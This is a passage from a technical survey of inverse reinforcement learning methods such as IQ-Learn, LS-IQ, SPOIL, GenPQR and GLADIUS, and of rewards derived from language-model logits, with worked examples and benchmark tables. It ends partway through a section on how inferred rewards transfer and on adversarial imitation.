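IQ-Learn repeatedly updates Q using batches of recorded steps. For each expert step, it computes V(s′) from the current Q and subtracts γV(s′) from Q(s,a) to get the implied reward. It then adjusts Q to raise the expert's implied rewards, less the penalty, and to lower the value of the starting states. It can estimate that value from other states too, because V(start) equals the discounted total of V(s) − γV(s′) along any set of trajectories from that start. The online version takes half of these states from the expert's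 record and half from the learner's own attempts. The offline version uses only the expert's record.

When actions are continuous, like the forces on a robot's joints, the log-sum-exp is too hard to compute, so a second network approximates the softmax policy. Garg and colleagues implemented the method by adding fewer than 15 lines of code to standard reinforcement-learning programs.

Their main online tests used simulated walking and running robots. The table gives average scores after training with one or ten expert demonstrations. In the one-demonstration tests, the baselines were GAIL and DAC, which are adversarial methods, and ValueDICE, which also learns a Q function but trains the policy adversarially.

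| Robot | Best rival, 1 demo | IQ-Learn, 1 demo | Behaviour cloning, 10 demos | IQ-Learn, 10 demos | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,312 | 3,546 | 1,345 | 3,529 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,081 | 5,077 | 2,701 | 5,154 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,108 | 5,134 | 3,730 | 5,212 | 5,274 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 2,272 | 4,683 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 645 | 5,227 | 2,057 | 5,288 | 5,313 |

The comparison with behaviour cloning is uneven because IQ-Learn could practise in the simulator and behaviour cloning could not. The other three methods could also practise, but they barely learned from one demonstration on the humanoid, the hardest robot to control. On six Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn came close to the expert's score in most, scoring 19 against 21 in Pong, for example, but it reached only 3,025 against 4,295 in BeamRider.

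In offline tests on three small control tasks, IQ-Learn outperformed behaviour cloning, ValueDICE and two other offline methods. With one demonstration, it matched the expert at swinging up a two-link pendulum and came close at balancing a pole on a cart. Setting the discount factor γ to zero, which removes the connection between states, made training on the pole task unstable, and the score declined. So linking action values through the dynamics helped even offline.

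Garg and colleagues also compared the inferred rewards with those used to train the experts. The correlation was 0.99 for the pole task and Hopper, 0.92 for a lunar lander, 0.86 for Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for Pong. An adversarial method reached 0.90 on Hopper. However, the Hopper figure compares totals for whole episodes. These totals can agree closely even if potential shaping has changed the reward for every step, so a high correlation between them is weak evidence that the rewards for individual steps are right. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and don't transfer easily to a new one.

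On a small grid, IQ-Learn produced rewards very similar to those from maximum entropy inference. It was more than three times as fast because it skipped the backward pass.

Other researchers have extended the method. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) adapts it to teams, and *DO-IQS* (2025) adapts it to problems of deciding when to stop. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) combines it with a learned model of the dynamics. Their agent plans a few steps ahead using rewards computed from Q, and it reached expert-level performance on complex walking and object-handling tasks.

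### States the expert never visited

In the offline version, the data constrain Q only at states in the expert's recordings. At other states, Q's values depend on how the network generalises, so a learner that reaches them acts on values the data don't support. More recordings of a careful expert may not help, because they will contain the same states.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that a class of offline value-based learners, including popular algorithms, can fail to match the expert even with unlimited data. The result assumes only that the learner can represent the expert's action values. To avoid this failure, they let the learner act and ask the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reaches. The online version of IQ-Learn also trains on states the learner reaches, but it gets no expert advice about them.

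### Random outcomes

The squared penalty causes a different problem when outcomes are random. It should apply to Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], which contains an average over next states, but each recorded step shows only one next state. Using that single state in place of the average gives

average of (Q(s,a) − γV(s′))² = (Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)])² + γ² × variance of V(s′)

Suppose there is no discount and an action with Q = 0 is equally likely to lead to a state worth 1 or −1. Its implied reward is 0, so the penalty should be 0. But calculating the reward separately from each outcome gives −1 or 1, and the squares of these average 1. Kang describes this bias for squared Bellman errors in general. More data doesn't reduce it, and it pushes the observer towards action values that differ too little between lucky and unlucky outcomes.

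Sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would remove the bias, because the product of the two resulting estimates has the right average. A simulator can supply both samples, but a record of human behaviour seldom can. The observer can also estimate E[V(s′)] with a separate model, but the result is only as accurate as the model. In a deterministic environment, such as a road network or a string of text, the variance is zero, so there is no bias.

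### Unstable training

Garg and colleagues found that penalising rewards only on the expert's steps was unstable for continuous actions, so in those tests they penalised the learner's steps as well. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what this change does. Suppose the expert takes some step on one journey in a thousand and the learner takes it on one in ten. With c = 1/2, the original formula gives that step a reward of 1 − 100 = −99, and the figure has no lower limit as the expert's frequency falls. With the penalty split equally between expert and learner, the solution is

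r(s,a) = (expert's frequency − learner's frequency) / (c × (expert's frequency + learner's frequency))

which gives −1.96 and can never go outside ±1/c, or ±2 here.

The split penalty also turns the problem into a regression. Completing the square shows that the objective pulls the implied reward towards 1/c on expert steps and −1/c on learner steps. This closely resembles SQIL, an earlier method by Reddy, Dragan and Levine that gives expert steps a reward of 1 and learner steps 0. But the penalty now also depends on the learner's policy, so the softmax of Q is no longer exactly the policy player's best reply. Al-Hafez and colleagues correct for this with an extra network, though the correction made little difference in their tests.

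A more harmful fault was that IQ-Learn assigned a value of zero to everything after an episode ended, such as when a robot fell. If a struggling learner gets a reward of about −1/c per step, then at γ = 0.99 staying upright gives it a total of about −100/c, while falling gives it −1/c once. The objective therefore favours falling. LS-IQ continues the same reward forever after the ending, so falling no longer improves the total. In a toy task where the learner had to reach a target without entering a zone that ended the episode, IQ-Learn failed to reach the target consistently, while the corrected version succeeded.

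Al-Hafez and colleagues also found that the scale of Q could drift. When a walking robot is recorded for a fixed time, each value depends on the next, and no terminal state fixes any of them. They instead used a fixed target, (1/c)/(1 − γ), for the action value of every expert step, and clipped the targets for other steps to the possible range. They justify the fixed target only by intuition and admit that it introduces a bias, but it improved results significantly. On six simulated robots with 1 to 25 demonstrations, LS-IQ performed as well as or better than IQ-Learn, SQIL and two adversarial methods.

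These repairs help imitation more than they help inference. If every expert step has the same target value, the inverse Bellman step gives them all roughly the same reward. A dull street and a good café on a traveller's route would then seem about equally rewarding.

Researchers have not settled on one method for stable training. Garg and colleagues replaced the value of the starting state with an estimate from many states because the original form overfitted. Li, Huang and Su returned to the starting state because it gave steadier estimates in their model. They also found that Q sometimes learned to separate expert from learner so well that the policy stopped improving, so they limited how sharply Q can change. *RIZE* (2025) adapts the penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives a statistical reason to keep some penalty, showing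 that the curvature of a reward penalty can make the error in a regularised version of the game fall in inverse proportion to the number of samples, even if the expert acts randomly.

### Inference as classification

Reading rewards out of a Q function predates IQ-Learn. In 2012, Klein, Geist, Piot and Pietquin inferred rewards by training a classifier to predict the expert's actions. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so the expert's action values are a sum of expected future feature totals with the same weights. The observer estimates those totals from the record and uses them as the classifier's inputs. The classifier's weights are the reward weights, so the method never solves the forward problem.

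At the junction, the feature is the number of busy roads crossed. The route via B has 1.269 crossings on average and the direct route has 2, a difference of 0.731. The log-odds at A are 1.313, of which 0.582 is the entropy of the choice at B. The weight on crossings is therefore (1.313 − 0.582)/0.731 = 1, the correct value. The 2012 method was for experts who always take the best action, so it had no entropy term. Without that term, the same calculation gives a weight of 1.8.

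A year later, Klein and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, treated its scores as action values and then calculated rewards from them. In 2014, Piot, Geist and Pietquin added a penalty on the implied reward to the classifier's training, and Garg and colleagues show that their own framework includes this method as a special case. IQ-Learn added the link to the game between reward and policy, which gave it a way to use the learner's own experience.

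### Solving one state at a time

Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, calculate rewards and action values together, working backwards from the end of the task. Like the Bayesian method, theirs applies the softmax rule to ordinary Bellman values. In a state whose successors already have values, the difference between two rewards is

r(s,a) − r(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) − γ × (best value after a − best value after b)

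Kalweit and colleagues write this as one linear equation per action. One equation is redundant, so there are many solutions. A solver that picks the smallest rewards gives 0.5 for walking and −0.5 for the bus at B. B is then worth 0.5, so the rewards at A differ by 1.313 − 0.5 = 0.813 and come out as 0.41 and −0.41. These numbers reproduce the 79% and the 73% exactly, but the true difference at A is 1. Kalweit and colleagues say their method can recover the true reward in closed form, but this requires the right normalisation and a decision-maker who fits their version of the softmax rule.

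The method is fast because it solves the decision problem once. If the task has no natural end, it sweeps through the states until the values settle. On a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects, it took under two minutes, compared with eight hours for maximum entropy inference. Its policy lost much less value, 0.09 against 11.58. The test suited this method because the 1.7 million recorded moves followed exactly the choice rule it assumes. With 256 or fewer demonstrations, a maximum entropy method with a neural network did better because it could generalise between similar cells.

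Kalweit and colleagues had a reward as well as a Q function, so they could add rules the expert had not followed. They inferred a reward for changing lanes from about half an hour of simulated driving, then recalculated the action values with a rule to keep right. The resulting driver never broke the rule and was only slightly slower than the expert.

### Solving for Q before the policy

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, play nearly the same game as IQ-Learn in the opposite order. Their score for a policy π and a function Q is the average, over the expert's states, of

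Q(s, expert's action) − [sum over a of π(a|s) Q(s,a)]

If Q is the learner's action-value function, this score is proportional to the expert's expected return minus the learner's. So if the candidate Qs include the learner's true action values, a policy that keeps the score low for every candidate must be almost as good as the expert.

The SPOIL algorithm starts with a policy that chooses actions at random and alternates between two updates. First, it finds the Q that gives the current policy the highest score on the recorded data. Then it multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ(s,a)), where η is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After many rounds, it returns one of the policies it has produced, picked at random.

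Without entropy and the penalty, IQ-Learn's objective is the same as SPOIL's. But IQ-Learn solves for the policy first, and without entropy the best policy jumps from one action to another as Q changes. Moulin and colleagues argue that this makes the objective hard to optimise and explains why IQ-Learn relies heavily on regularisation. SPOIL changes the policy gradually, which also lets them prove how close the policy's return comes to the expert's. On the three small control tasks from IQ-Learn's offline tests, SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than behaviour cloning.

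However, SPOIL is an imitation method and doesn't estimate what the expert values. Each Q it computes is the one that makes the current learner look worst, so Q changes as the learner improves. To get the traveller's action values at the junction, an observer would have to use the final policy's log-probabilities, as with behaviour cloning.

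## How can costs be separated from inferred values?

An observer who knows an agent's action values can recover the reward for each step with the inverse Bellman step, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], which subtracts the discounted expected value of the next state from the action's value. If the values are exact and the dynamics are known, no further calculation is needed. If the values are estimated, errors that are small relative to the values can still be larger than the reward, and each observed transition includes only one of the next states the action could have led to.

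### Small differences between large numbers

Suppose a shopkeeper gets a reward of 1 every day forever. The value of being open is then 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99, and the day's reward is today's value minus tomorrow's discounted value, or 100 − 99. The table shows the inferred reward when the estimates of today's and tomorrow's values are each wrong by 1%, in opposite directions. The true reward is 1 in every row.

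| Discount γ | True value | Today 1% too high, tomorrow 1% too low | Today 1% too low, tomorrow 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.99 | −0.99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20.99 | −18.99 |

At a discount of 0.99, errors of 1% can triple the reward or turn it into a cost.

Errors that both values share affect the inferred reward much less. If both are 1% too high, the inferred reward is 1.01 instead of 1. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant C to every value leaves an error of only (1 − γ)C in the Bellman equation. At γ = 0.99, values that are all too high by 50 change the inferred reward by 0.5. Values that almost satisfy the Bellman equation may therefore still be far from the truth.

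### One next state in place of an average

A reward calculated from a single recorded next state is noisy but correct on average. Its square is too large on average, by γ² times the variance of V(s′), and the same bias affects IQ-Learn's penalty. This bias causes problems when an observer fits the values by minimizing squared errors.

Suppose a ferry is equally likely to reach a good harbour or a bad one, and future rewards are not discounted. The observer knows the crossing has a reward of 0, and known rewards at the harbours put their values at 1 and −1. The observer estimates these values as x and −x, so the squared error at either harbour is (x − 1)². The estimated values average to zero whatever x is, so the crossing should add no error. But an observer who squares the error separately for each crossing adds x². The sum (x − 1)² + x² is smallest at x = 0.5, so the harbours seem only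 half as different as they are. More data won't correct this, and every other reward the observer calculates at the good harbour will be 0.5 too low.

### Choice probabilities first

Economists found a way to avoid both repeated planning and the final subtraction when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In 1993, Hotz and Miller proposed estimating the choice probabilities from the record before looking for the reward. These probabilities already reflect the decision-maker's planning, so the observer can use them to calculate what follows each action. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, set out the calculation for a reward θz(s,a), where z is a feature and θ its weight:

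h(s,a) = z(s,a) + γE[h(s′,a′)]

g(s,a) = γE[g(s′,a′) − log π(a′|s′)]

Q(s,a) = θh(s,a) + g(s,a)

The averages are over the next state and the action that people take there. So h is the expected total of the feature from now on, and g is the expected total of future entropy.

At the junction, let z be the number of busy roads crossed and θ = −w. Going via B has h = 1.269 and g = 0.582, and going direct has h = 2 and g = 0. The observer calculates these four numbers once, and then only has to take a softmax of −1.269w + 0.582 and −2w to test each weight. The result matches the observed 79% going via B when w = 1. In the nested method, the observer had to work backwards from home again for every trial weight.

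The calculated values are exact only at the true weight. At w = 2, a traveller who planned again for that weight would take the bus less often, and "via B" would be worth −1.873, whereas the formula gives −1.956. This does not affect the result if the recorded frequencies are right, because the search ends at the true weight. Errors in the frequencies do affect the inferred weight, though often only slightly. If the record showed 20% taking the bus at B instead of 27%, with the split at A unchanged, the inferred weight would be 1.02. The error is small because the traveller's own policy is the best one, and slight departures from a best policy barely reduce the expected value.

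Aguirregabiria and Mira proved a general version of this result in 2002, which Adusumilli and Eckardt cite. With discrete states, errors in the estimated choice probabilities have no first-order effect on the weights. The result doesn't extend to continuous states, and in small samples these estimators can be heavily biased. Hotz and Miller's original estimator is also somewhat less statistically efficient than maximum likelihood. Aguirregabiria and Mira recovered much of the lost efficiency by replacing the recorded frequencies with the model's predictions and repeating the estimation.

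Calculating h and g still requires the dynamics. Kang notes that with d continuous state variables, the error of a flexible estimate of the dynamics shrinks only as N^(−c/d), where N is the number of records and c depends on how smooth the dynamics are. If c is 1, halving the error takes twice the data with one variable and about a thousand times the data with ten. The observer must then use the estimate to predict roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, usually by simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reduce the computation such simulations require.

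In some problems, the distant future cancels out when two choices are compared. A garage that replaces a bus engine today and one that waits until tomorrow will both have a new engine by the day after, so the two choices differ only in what happens before then. Economists call this finite dependence. Adusumilli and Eckardt note that it is uncommon when several decision-makers respond to one another.

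### Learning from consecutive steps

Adusumilli and Eckardt, whose article appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, dispense with the model of the dynamics. They use temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for one step to agree with what happened on that step plus the estimate for the next. They write h(s,a) as φ(s,a)·ω, a weighted sum of chosen basis functions φ, and find the weights ω that make

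average of φ(s,a) × [z(s,a) + γφ(s′,a′)·ω − φ(s,a)·ω] = 0

over all pairs of consecutive steps in the record. They find g in the same way. The equation is linear, with one unknown per basis function, so a computer can solve it in a single step even when the states are continuous. The next state enters without a square, so using one recorded next state adds noise but no variance term.

If every state and action has its own basis function, the estimate is identical to the conventional one. The method also simplifies models of competing firms, because the recorded next state already reflects what the rivals did and the researcher doesn't have to average over their possible actions. Adusumilli and Eckardt found their method substantially faster than existing ones when a model lacks finite dependence, and about as fast otherwise. Their preprint supports the method with preliminary simulations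 of the bus garage.

Kang warns that temporal-difference learning can fail to converge, and gives an example with two places, where the first always leads to the second and the second leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The observer estimates the values as θ and 2θ, with γ = 0.99, and 99% of the data come from the first place. If θ starts at 1, the first place has an estimate of 1 and a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so its updates raise θ. The second place has an estimate of 2 and a target of 1.98, so its updates lower θ slightly, but they are too small and rare to offset the increase. The estimates therefore grow without limit.

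This happens because the mix of places in the data differs from the mix that the assumed policy would produce. It is a risk when the observer follows only the action with a known reward, as in Kang's version of the method. Adusumilli and Eckardt's equation is based on the actions that people took, and they prove that it has a single solution if γ is below 1 and no basis function is redundant. In both versions, if no weighted sum of the basis functions equals the true h, the solution is an approximation, and more data won't remove the error.

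### Classification, then regression

The methods described so far find the weights of a few chosen features. Van der Laan and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, let the reward be any function of state and action. Their method, GenPQR (generalised policy-to-Q-to-reward), starts with the log-policy reward and finds the shaping that makes it satisfy a normalisation. As before, the normalisation requires the average reward in each state, taken over actions with known weights μ(a|s), to equal a known value g(s). Putting all the weight on one action gives the usual assumption in economics that the reward for that action is known.

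The observer first trains a classifier to predict actions and takes the logarithm of its probabilities, u(s,a). The next step is to evaluate an imaginary decision-maker who follows μ and receives u(s,a) − g(s) at every step:

Q^μ(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γE[sum over a′ of μ(a′|s′) Q^μ(s′,a′)]

Their theorem gives the one reward that fits both the observed policy and the normalisation:

r(s,a) = Q^μ(s,a) − [sum over a′ of μ(a′|s) Q^μ(s,a′)] + g(s)

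The table applies it to the junction, where the observer knows that "direct" has a reward of −2 and "walk" a reward of 0.

| Action | Log-probability u | Known reward g | Q^μ | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| via B | −0.238 | −2 | 1.449 | −1 |
| direct | −1.551 | −2 | 0.449 | −2 |
| walk | −0.313 | 0 | −0.313 | 0 |
| bus | −1.313 | 0 | −1.313 | −1 |

For the actions with known rewards, Q^μ is 0.449 and −0.313, which equal −V(A) and −V(B). In general, the average of Q^μ under μ is −V(s). The regression therefore gives the missing level of each state value.

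The equation for Q^μ contains no maximum or log-sum-exp, so the observer only has to evaluate a policy, not find one. Van der Laan and colleagues do this by repeated regression. Each round freezes the previous estimate, uses it to calculate a target for every recorded step, and fits a new function to the targets. Random next states make the targets noisy, but regression averages out the noise, so the ferry problem doesn't arise. The last step subtracts two quantities for the same state, which cancels any error that is the same for every action in that state.

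The discount still matters. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the reward's root-mean-square error is at most

√C × {error in Q^μ + [1 + γ√K/(1 − γ)] × error in u}

Here C is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to the observed probability of the action. K, which contains C as a factor, measures how well the record covers the states and actions that matter under μ. In the best case both are 1, and the error in u is multiplied by 10 at γ = 0.9 and by 100 at γ = 0.99. If the known reward belongs to an action that people choose only 4% of the time, C is 25 and K is at least 25. The error in Q^μ then counts five times as much as in the best case, and at γ = 0.9 the error in u counts at least 23 times as much. An observer who knows the average reward under the observed policy can set μ = π, which makes C equal to 1. These are worst-case limits, not typical errors, but they are a reason to prefer normalisations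 that involve common actions. Near-deterministic behaviour causes a similar problem, because the logarithm of a very small probability is hard to estimate.

GenPQR extends DeepPQR, published by Geng and colleagues in 2020. DeepPQR requires one action with a known reward, and learns that action's value only from the steps where the expert took it. It then needs another regression to infer the other actions' rewards. GenPQR uses every step and skips that regression. Van der Laan and colleagues compared the two methods in DeepPQR's simulated environment, giving both the same estimated policy. The table shows the mean squared error of the inferred rewards, averaged over 100 runs.

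| Recorded trajectories | Share of steps with the known-reward action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR also took about 30% less time. Its advantage nearly disappears in the last row, where DeepPQR had over 6,000 steps with the known-reward action. Keeping 2,500 trajectories but raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced those steps to about 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

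Another test used two datasets with 20 possible actions. One recorded states and actions but no rewards, and the other recorded states and outcomes but no actions. With 5,000 trajectories in the second dataset, using the average outcome in each state as the normalisation gave an error of 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with a single known reward and 2.25 for DeepPQR. With 100 outcome trajectories, using the average was no better than using the single known reward. Actions in this environment have deterministic results, so none of these tests shows how well the regressions work when results are random.

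Belomestny and colleagues also fit the policy first, by penalised maximum likelihood, but their method does not require any reward to be known. They use least squares to choose one of the rewards that fit the policy, and prove how fast the estimate converges to it. This choice gives the estimator a well-defined target, but they acknowledge that it does not remove the ambiguity about what the expert wanted.

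### Fitting the value and the next value together

In a two-step method, the regression inherits the classifier's mistakes. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, train two functions side by side instead. One is Q(s,a). The other, ζ(s,a), predicts the value of the next state. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, adjusts Q to reduce

−log π_Q(a|s) + [if a has a known reward: (r(s,a) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s,a))²]

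averaged over the record, where π_Q is the softmax of Q and V is its log-sum-exp. The first term fits the observed choices, which fixes the differences between actions in each state. The squared terms fix the missing level, using only actions whose rewards the observer knows.

The last term removes the bias that random outcomes cause. GLADIUS alternates between adjusting Q and training ζ to predict V(s′) from s and a. The best prediction is the average E[V(s′)], and its mean squared error is the variance of V(s′). In the ferry example, ζ is 0 and the last term subtracts x², which leaves (x − 1)². This is smallest at the correct answer, x = 1. After training, the observer calculates every reward as Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a), without modelling the dynamics.

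Kang and colleagues prove that training converges to the best solution even though the loss is not convex. They use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the slope is zero only at the minimum, so gradient descent can't stop elsewhere. The root-mean-square error in Q has one part that shrinks as N^(−1/2) with N records and another that shrinks, at best, as T^(−1/4) with T training steps. Halving the first part takes four times as many records, and halving the second takes at least sixteen times as many steps. The theorem bounds the error in Q, but the inferred reward also contains the error in ζ.

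The proof assumes that the network can represent the true action values, and that training can adjust the network's output at each data point independently. Very wide networks satisfy the second assumption under standard conditions, but a network with fewer parameters than data points can't.

The main tests simulate the bus garage. Maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage, a new engine costs 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The table shows the average percentage error in the inferred rewards. Rust's nested method had an advantage because it was given the dynamics and the correct formula for the reward. SAmQ, which Geng and colleagues published in 2023, groups similar states before planning.

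| Recorded buses | GLADIUS | Rust's method | SAmQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44% | 3.62% | 4.92% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% | 0.71% | 1.55% |
| 5,000 | 0.12% | 0.40% | Out of memory |

GLADIUS scored better than Rust's method despite having less information. Kang and colleagues explain that the score weights each mileage by how often it occurs, and about 70% of recorded maintenance decisions were at the lowest mileage. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS got the reward there exactly right, while Rust's method was off by 1.2%. At a mileage of 10, which didn't appear in the data, GLADIUS gave −9.36 instead of −10, and Rust's method gave −10.12. Having the correct formula therefore helped Rust's method in states missing from the data. A researcher who wants to predict what the garage would do if engines became more expensive needs accurate rewards in those states.

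In a harder version, the researchers added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state without telling the algorithms that they were irrelevant. GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2% with two such variables to 11.4% with 100. SAmQ had errors of 1.8% with two and 2.8% with five, and gave no result with 20 or more. GLADIUS's performance is impressive, but the convergence theorem can't explain it. With 100 extra variables, the network had two hidden layers of ten units and about a thousand parameters, while the training data contained about 80,000 steps, nearly all in different states.

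IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning had errors of 46% to 119% in the basic test. These errors are not evidence of poor estimation, because neither method uses the known reward that identifies the true reward. IQ-Learn's penalty does select a reward, but it differs from the one used to calculate the errors.

### Rewards from a language model's logits

A language model chooses one token after another. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. As Kang and colleagues note for such deterministic cases, there is no variance to correct and ζ is unnecessary. If the logits are soft action values, the inverse Bellman step without a discount is

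reward of a token = its logit − log-sum-exp of the logits at the next position

which anyone with access to the logits can calculate. *Generalist Reward Models* (2025) defines such a reward for any model that has learned to predict the next token, and proves that it is equivalent to one from offline inverse reinforcement learning. In its tests, this reward judged answers better than prompting a language model to act as the judge, and in some cases better than reward models trained on human preferences.

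The unstated normalisation is the level of the logits. Suppose the first token of an answer is "Yes" or "No", with logits of 2 and 1, and that two equally likely tokens can follow "Yes", each with a logit of 0. The log-sum-exp of the later logits is 0.693, so "Yes" has a reward of 2 − 0.693 = 1.307 and the token after it has a reward of 0. Adding 3 to both later logits leaves the probability of every text unchanged, but it lowers the reward of "Yes" to −1.693 and raises that of the next token to 3. The levels depend on incidental features of training, such as the starting weights, and there is no general reason for them to equal the values of the texts.

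The total for the answer is 1.307 in both versions, because the log-sum-exps cancel from one token to the next. For any complete answer,

total reward = log-sum-exp at the start + log-probability of the answer

if nothing has value after the end. The first term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so this reward ranks them exactly as their log-probabilities do. A test in which the score has to pick the better of two complete answers is therefore a test of the model's log-probabilities. It gives no information about whether the rewards of individual tokens are right.

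In *From r to Q\** (2024), Rafailov and colleagues apply the same reading to models trained by direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. A token's score is a constant times the difference between its log-probability under the trained model and its log-probability under the model before that training. They found that beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and extends the most likely ones, gave better answers than the trained model's ordinary output. They also argue that the token scores can be used to assign credit to particular parts of an answer.

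Using log-probabilities removes the arbitrary level of the logits, but only by treating every unfinished text as having a value of zero, as the log-policy reward does. The scores are therefore advantages relative to the earlier model. An advantage falls when a token makes the expected result worse, so it helps find the token at which an answer went wrong, but it doesn't separate a token's own worth from the worth of what it makes possible. The preference data can't separate them either, because people compared complete answers, and shaping changes the totals of all answers to a prompt by the same amount.

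An economist might instead treat stopping as an action with a known reward of zero, like a firm's exit from a market. The value of a text would then be minus the log-probability of stopping there. Suppose a model stops after "The capital of France is" one time in a million, and after "The capital of France is Paris." half the time. The texts' values are then 13.8 and 0.7. If the model continues the first text with "Paris." 90% of the time, and we count that as one token, the token's reward is −0.1 + 13.8 − 0.7 = 13.0, while its log-probability is −0.1. The reward is large because we assumed that stopping in mid-sentence is no worse than stopping at the end, so the low probability of stopping in mid-sentence is interpreted as a high value for the unfinished sentence. This assumption is no more plausible than the others, but it is explicit, so a reader can reject it.

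## Do inferred costs predict better when the world changes?

Replanning with the true reward gives the right forecast when the dynamics change, but replanning with another reward that fits the same behaviour may not. After the diversion at the junction, for example, replanning with the log-policy reward gave a forecast of 79% going via B instead of the correct 73%. An inferred reward therefore has an advantage over a policy or a value only if the observer has separated the reward from the values. The usual scores seldom show whether the observer has done this, because researchers calculate most of them in the same world where they recorded the behaviour.

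### What the usual scores measure

Held-out choice likelihood is the probability a model assigns to recorded choices it was not fitted to. The return in the training environment is the true reward an agent collects after planning with the inferred reward. Inverse learning error is the difference in true value between the expert's policy and the policy planned from the inferred reward. All three measures depend only on the policy, so they are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour.

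In a simulation, researchers know the true reward, so they can compare the inferred reward with it directly. The table gives the results for the log-policy reward at the junction.

| Score | Log-policy reward | Distinguishes it from the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choice likelihood | Same as for the true reward | No |
| Return in the training environment | Same as for the true reward | No |
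| Inverse learning error | 0 | No |
| Correlation of whole-journey totals | 1 | No |
| Correlation of single-step rewards | 0.75 | Yes |
| EPIC distance | Above 0 | Yes |
| STARC distance, original roads | 0 | No |
| STARC distance, direct road diverted to B | 0.13 | Yes |

Shaping changes every journey's total by the same amount, so correlations between totals, such as IQ-Learn's, can't detect it. A correlation of single-step rewards detects shaping, but it is also lowered by shaping that would do no harm in a new environment. Numerical distance is also a poor measure of how similar two rewards are. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that doubling a reward can move it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

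EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), is a distance that ignores shaping. It first replaces each reward r(s,a,s′) with

C(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[γr(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γr(S,A,S′)]

where the states S and S′ and the action A are random draws from fixed distributions. If r contains a potential, every Φ in this expression cancels. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, so scale and added constants make no difference either.

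Whether EPIC separates a shaped reward from the true one depends on how the learner represents the shaping. If the shaping depends on the state actually reached, as in γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the distance is zero. This is correct, because the term adjusts when an action leads to a different state, so the shaping leaves the policy unchanged under any dynamics. The log-policy reward is a single number for each state and action, and it includes the value of the state that the action led to under the old dynamics. EPIC draws next states at random without regard to the dynamics, so it doesn't cancel that value.

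STARC distances depend on the dynamics. In one version, the researcher picks a reference policy and replaces each reward with its advantage under that policy, which removes all shaping under the chosen dynamics, then rescales both sets of advantages to the same size and measures the distance between them. At the junction, with a random reference policy, the distance is exactly zero on the original roads and 0.13 after the diversion, on a scale from 0 to 2. To test transfer, a researcher therefore has to calculate the distance with the new dynamics.

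Because EPIC ignores the dynamics, it compares rewards even on impossible steps, such as a jump across a maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such steps because its training data contained none, and proposes DARD, a version that uses the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits the worst loss from optimising the wrong reward, and that a large distance means a large loss is possible. They show that EPIC gives neither guarantee under their definition of loss. In EPIC's original tests, however, the distance between learned and true rewards predicted the returns of policies trained on the learned rewards, even in unseen environments.

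### Adversarial imitation

Some popular imitation methods produce a signal that looks like a reward but is of no use in a new environment. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner earns more for steps that look like the expert's. A fully trained classifier gives each step the probability

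D(s,a) = expert's frequency / (expert's frequency + learner's frequency)

of having come from the expert, and the learner's reward is log D. The frequencies count how often each of them takes action a in state s.

Rawat and Rust explain that these frequencies depend on the dynamics, so the reward does too. Suppose a learner at the junction goes via B on only half its journeys, but from B chooses between walking and the bus exactly as the traveller does. D is then 0.61 for both ways home from B, because the learner reaches B less often than the traveller. Once the learner matches the traveller, D is 0.5 everywhere. GAIL produces a policy, but Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that its classifier is unsuitable as a reward.

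### Splitting the signal in two

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to recover a reward that still works when the dynamics change. Their classifier has the form

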